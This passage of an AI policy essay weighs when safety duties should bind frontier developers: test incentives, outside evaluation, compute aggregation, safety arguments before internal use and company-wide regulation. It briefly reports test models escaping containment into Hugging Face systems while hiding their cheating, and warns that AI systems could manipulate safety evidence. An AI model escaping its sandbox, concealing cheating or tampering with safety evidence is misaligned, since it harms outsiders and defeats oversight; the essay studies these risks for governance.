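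However, an early test can miss abilities that later training brings out. Someone also has to run the tests, and the developer may have a reason not to. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its pace of progress or its models qualify. California's quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer has made. In both cases, a developer that hasn't reached a conclusion has little to report.

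A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a test costs t, and there is a probability p that it reveals a capability whose duties cost D. Knowing the result is worth V to the developer, which might fix a fault before customers find it. A developer that cared only about money would skip the test if

t + pD > V

As an invented example, let the test cost $2 million, the duties $50 million, and let the knowledge be worth $5 million.

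| Chance that the test reveals the capability | t + pD | Saved by not testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 million | $2 million |
| 30% | $17 million | $12 million |
| 60% | $32 million | $27 million |

The developer has the most to gain from skipping the test when the model is most likely to have the dangerous capability. Testing late also saves money if the model has the capability. If the $50 million covers a year of safeguards, each month of delay saves more than $4 million.

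Real companies have other motives, including their reputation and their employees' consciences. Two have disclosed findings that brought them extra work and unwelcome attention. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, and Anthropic told its investors that it had met its threshold for automated research.

CSET cites a review from 2025 or earlier in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. This is a reason not to design rules that reward companies for avoiding tests, although it doesn't show that any company has done so on purpose.

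### How to remove the reward for not looking

The most direct remedy is to reverse the default, so that the law treats an untested model as having the dangerous capability. In the example with a 30% chance, skipping the test would then cost the developer the full $50 million, while testing would cost $12 million on average, after subtracting the value of the result. OpenAI applied a version of this rule to Astra when it tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out the capability.

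Reversing the default gives developers a new incentive to test badly, because a weak test that finds nothing frees them from the duties. They could also change their standards after seeing the result. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this second problem by making signatories define acceptable risk in advance, although they still choose the level themselves. CSET notes that defining it in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

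**Fixed dates** for testing prevent delay, but developers can schedule work around them. If a test is due on the first of the month, a developer can merge its specialised models on the second, and the K2 Team's merge took only minutes. Anthropic's experience with a three-month schedule also suggests that frequent deadlines can leave too little time for better tests. A rule could set a maximum interval between tests and require an extra one after certain events, such as a merge or the first use by staff.

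**Outside testing** takes the choice of method away from the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if their developers agree, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A bill in the US Senate, S. 2938, would go further by creating a Department of Energy program for standardised and classified tests, including simulated attacks. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's summary. If refusing a test counted as a violation, the fines would cancel out the $12 million saving within 12 days.

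Outside tests are weaker if the testers lack the right checkpoint, deep access, enough skilled people or independence from the developer. If the developer chooses its evaluator and can block publication of the findings, some of the original incentive remains. A government program avoids that problem, but it could become a bottleneck if every developer needed the same few experts.

**A duty covering what the developer should have known** gives developers less to gain from deliberate ignorance. Courts already apply this idea in negligence cases, and the EU applies a similar standard when it asks whether a company modifying a model can be expected to know how much compute went into training the original. A regulator could judge what the developer should have known from evidence that exists without special testing, such as scores on ordinary benchmarks, staff's growing reliance on the model,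 or what similar models can do.

The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the developer's saving. If the chance of detection is 25%, a developer in the example with a 30% chance of danger would have a 7.5% chance (0.3 × 0.25) of being fined, so the fine would have to be $160 million to cancel a saving of $12 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

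Deciding what a developer should have known is difficult, however. Anthropic's records contained evidence of the January 2026 break-in by Opus 4.6 for seven months before anyone noticed it, and a first search missed it. A court would have to decide when a reasonable search would have found the evidence, and hindsight could make it look easier to find than it was. The law could reduce this uncertainty by specifying which records a developer must keep and how often it must check them.

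**Aggregation** stops a developer from avoiding a threshold by dividing its work. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains Larch, another does the post-training and a third makes the upgrade. They use 4.8, 3.0 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, each below California's threshold of 10^26, but the total is 1.13 × 10^26. American tax courts face similar tactics and can treat a series of linked steps as a single transaction. An AI rule could add up work by companies under common control or with a common plan. Unrelated companies that modify the same open model would need a separate rule, because they may not know what the others did.

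Adding up the stages works only if the regulator knows about all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check for hidden training runs or work divided across reporting boundaries. Records from cloud companies could help, but rules for reporting them also need thresholds. The revoked Executive Order 14110 covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Larch's 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^19, one-fifth of that threshold, so its developer could have trained the model on a rented cluster that the order did not cover.

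No single remedy is enough. The reversed default gives the developer a reason to test, outside evaluators make it harder to test badly, and aggregation keeps the developer from dividing a model until no part of it needs testing. A duty based on what the developer should have known is a useful backstop for cases nobody anticipated.

### A safety argument before staff rely on a model

A different approach is to require developers to show that a model is safe enough before their own staff begin to depend on it. Stix and colleagues favor tests and a system card before internal use. Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety once their systems reach certain thresholds. It expects the risk of sabotage to arise first with models that AI companies use extensively themselves, because these models could influence the training of their successors and the evidence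 people see about safety.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and that burden can grow as the model improves. At first, the developer might only have to show that the model is too weak to carry out serious sabotage undetected. Later, the developer would need some combination of limited access, code review, close monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

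Anthropic thinks third parties would ideally decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It allows one argument to cover a broad category of models, so researchers wouldn't have to write a new one for every checkpoint. But it warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the finished argument might not notice the manipulation.

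The developer has to run the model to gather evidence, and testing can do harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated setup and into some of Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their instructions.

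A duty that began with everyday internal use would have come too late for Hugging Face. Developers therefore need to contain a model before the first test that gives it tools, but the full safety argument can come later. A serious incident should also trigger a report at any stage of development. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. It contrasts this with recent doubts about whether US state laws could handle similar events.

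### Waiting for release

A duty that applies only at release is the easiest for developers to meet, and people who would regulate AI mainly through its uses tend to prefer it. By then, the developer knows what it plans to sell, evaluators can test the finished version, and no one has to assess models that were abandoned along the way. The K2 Team, for example, would have had to assess only the six finished models instead of all 380 checkpoints.

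Waiting also has serious drawbacks. It doesn't protect outsiders from harm by an unreleased model, and the obligations come too late if someone has already stolen the weights. Douglas's objection applies too, because a refusal at this point would come after the developer had paid for the training and perhaps promised the model to customers. If a regulator finds a problem that requires retraining, the developer will have strong reasons to argue for a quick filter instead.

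According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Checks just before release can catch dangers that earlier tests missed, but developers can't prepare for a standard they don't know. Publishing the criteria would let developers test against them during training, when changes are cheaper.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

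All these proposals need some definition of the model and the stage it has reached. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding much of this by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

Company-wide duties can cover everything between one named model and the next. A duty to protect all valuable weights applies to Larch's checkpoints, merged versions and research copies without anyone deciding whether they are the same model. A duty to supervise AI agents applies from the first day of internal use. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research already applies at the company level.

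*The California Report*, published a month before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, warns that company-based thresholds could cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in sales that spends $40 million a year on AI would count as a major AI developer under a threshold based on total revenue, but not under a threshold of $500 million in AI research spending. California's SB 53 addresses this problem by applying its heavier duties only to companies that have both high revenue and a model above its compute threshold.

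A law aimed only at large developers would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Distillation and better methods let a company or university produce capable models on a modest budget. A separate capability trigger could cover such a developer, though someone would first have to notice the model.

Regulating the company also doesn't settle when it has to act. Security, record-keeping and whistleblower protection can run continuously, but a test has to be run on a particular model at a particular time. A law that required large developers to test "regularly" would reopen the arguments about intervals, checkpoints and upgrades. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore a good way to choose who has duties, but some of those duties still need a trigger based on models.

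An industry body could fill in those details. Lawfare describes a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body could update its test schedule much faster than Congress could amend a statute. The main criticisms are that the companies might capture the body or that it might overregulate them. Lawfare argues that carefully designing the body's governance and supervision can limit both risks.

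The content of the duties matters as much as who has them. ARI complains that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. In California, for example, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, but it writes the framework itself. Moving that duty to an earlier stage would let the public see a weak framework sooner but wouldn't make it stronger.

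### Matching each duty to a stage

The timing of each duty should depend on how burdensome it would be early on and whether anyone could repair the damage if it came late. A phone call may be enough to make up for a late notice, but if a model is stolen because security measures came too late, nobody can recover every copy.

| Duty | When it should begin | Cost of starting then | Consequence of starting too late |
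|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator | When the developer reserves the chips | An estimate and a form | The regulator can't prepare |
| Secure the weights | Before there is a checkpoint worth stealing | High, including slower research | Usually permanent, because thieves can copy the file |
| Contain the model | Before the first test with tools | Moderate | Harm to outsiders, some of it permanent |
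| Run lighter tests | At set points during training | Low if automated | The developer has to change a finished model |
| Make a safety argument | Before staff rely on the model or it works unsupervised | Moderate | Misuse, or research that nobody can trust |
| Publish an assessment | By the first outside use | Low, since the evidence already exists | The public is uninformed for a time |

Security needs the most lead time. Larch reaches its predecessor's effective compute on day 4 of pre-training, so whatever protection the older model needed should be ready by then. The developer can add stronger protection in steps, as long as each step is finished before the model needs it. It would be safer to have the finished model's security in place from day 1, but that would slow down work on early checkpoints that are no better than models anyone can download.

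Publication can wait longer because an early report would give rivals and thieves useful information about a model that customers can't use yet. The regulator shouldn't have to wait, so Larch's developer could send it a confidential safety argument before internal use and publish most of that argument at release. A model that the company never plans to sell would still need a fixed publication date, perhaps six months after staff begin to rely on it.

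The duty to halt applies during training, internal use and hosted release, because a developer can pause a training run, restrict its own staff's access or withdraw a hosted model. Each of these is easier if the developer decides in advance what result would make it stop. If it plans to publish the weights, it must complete the full assessment and any outside tests before the upload, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.
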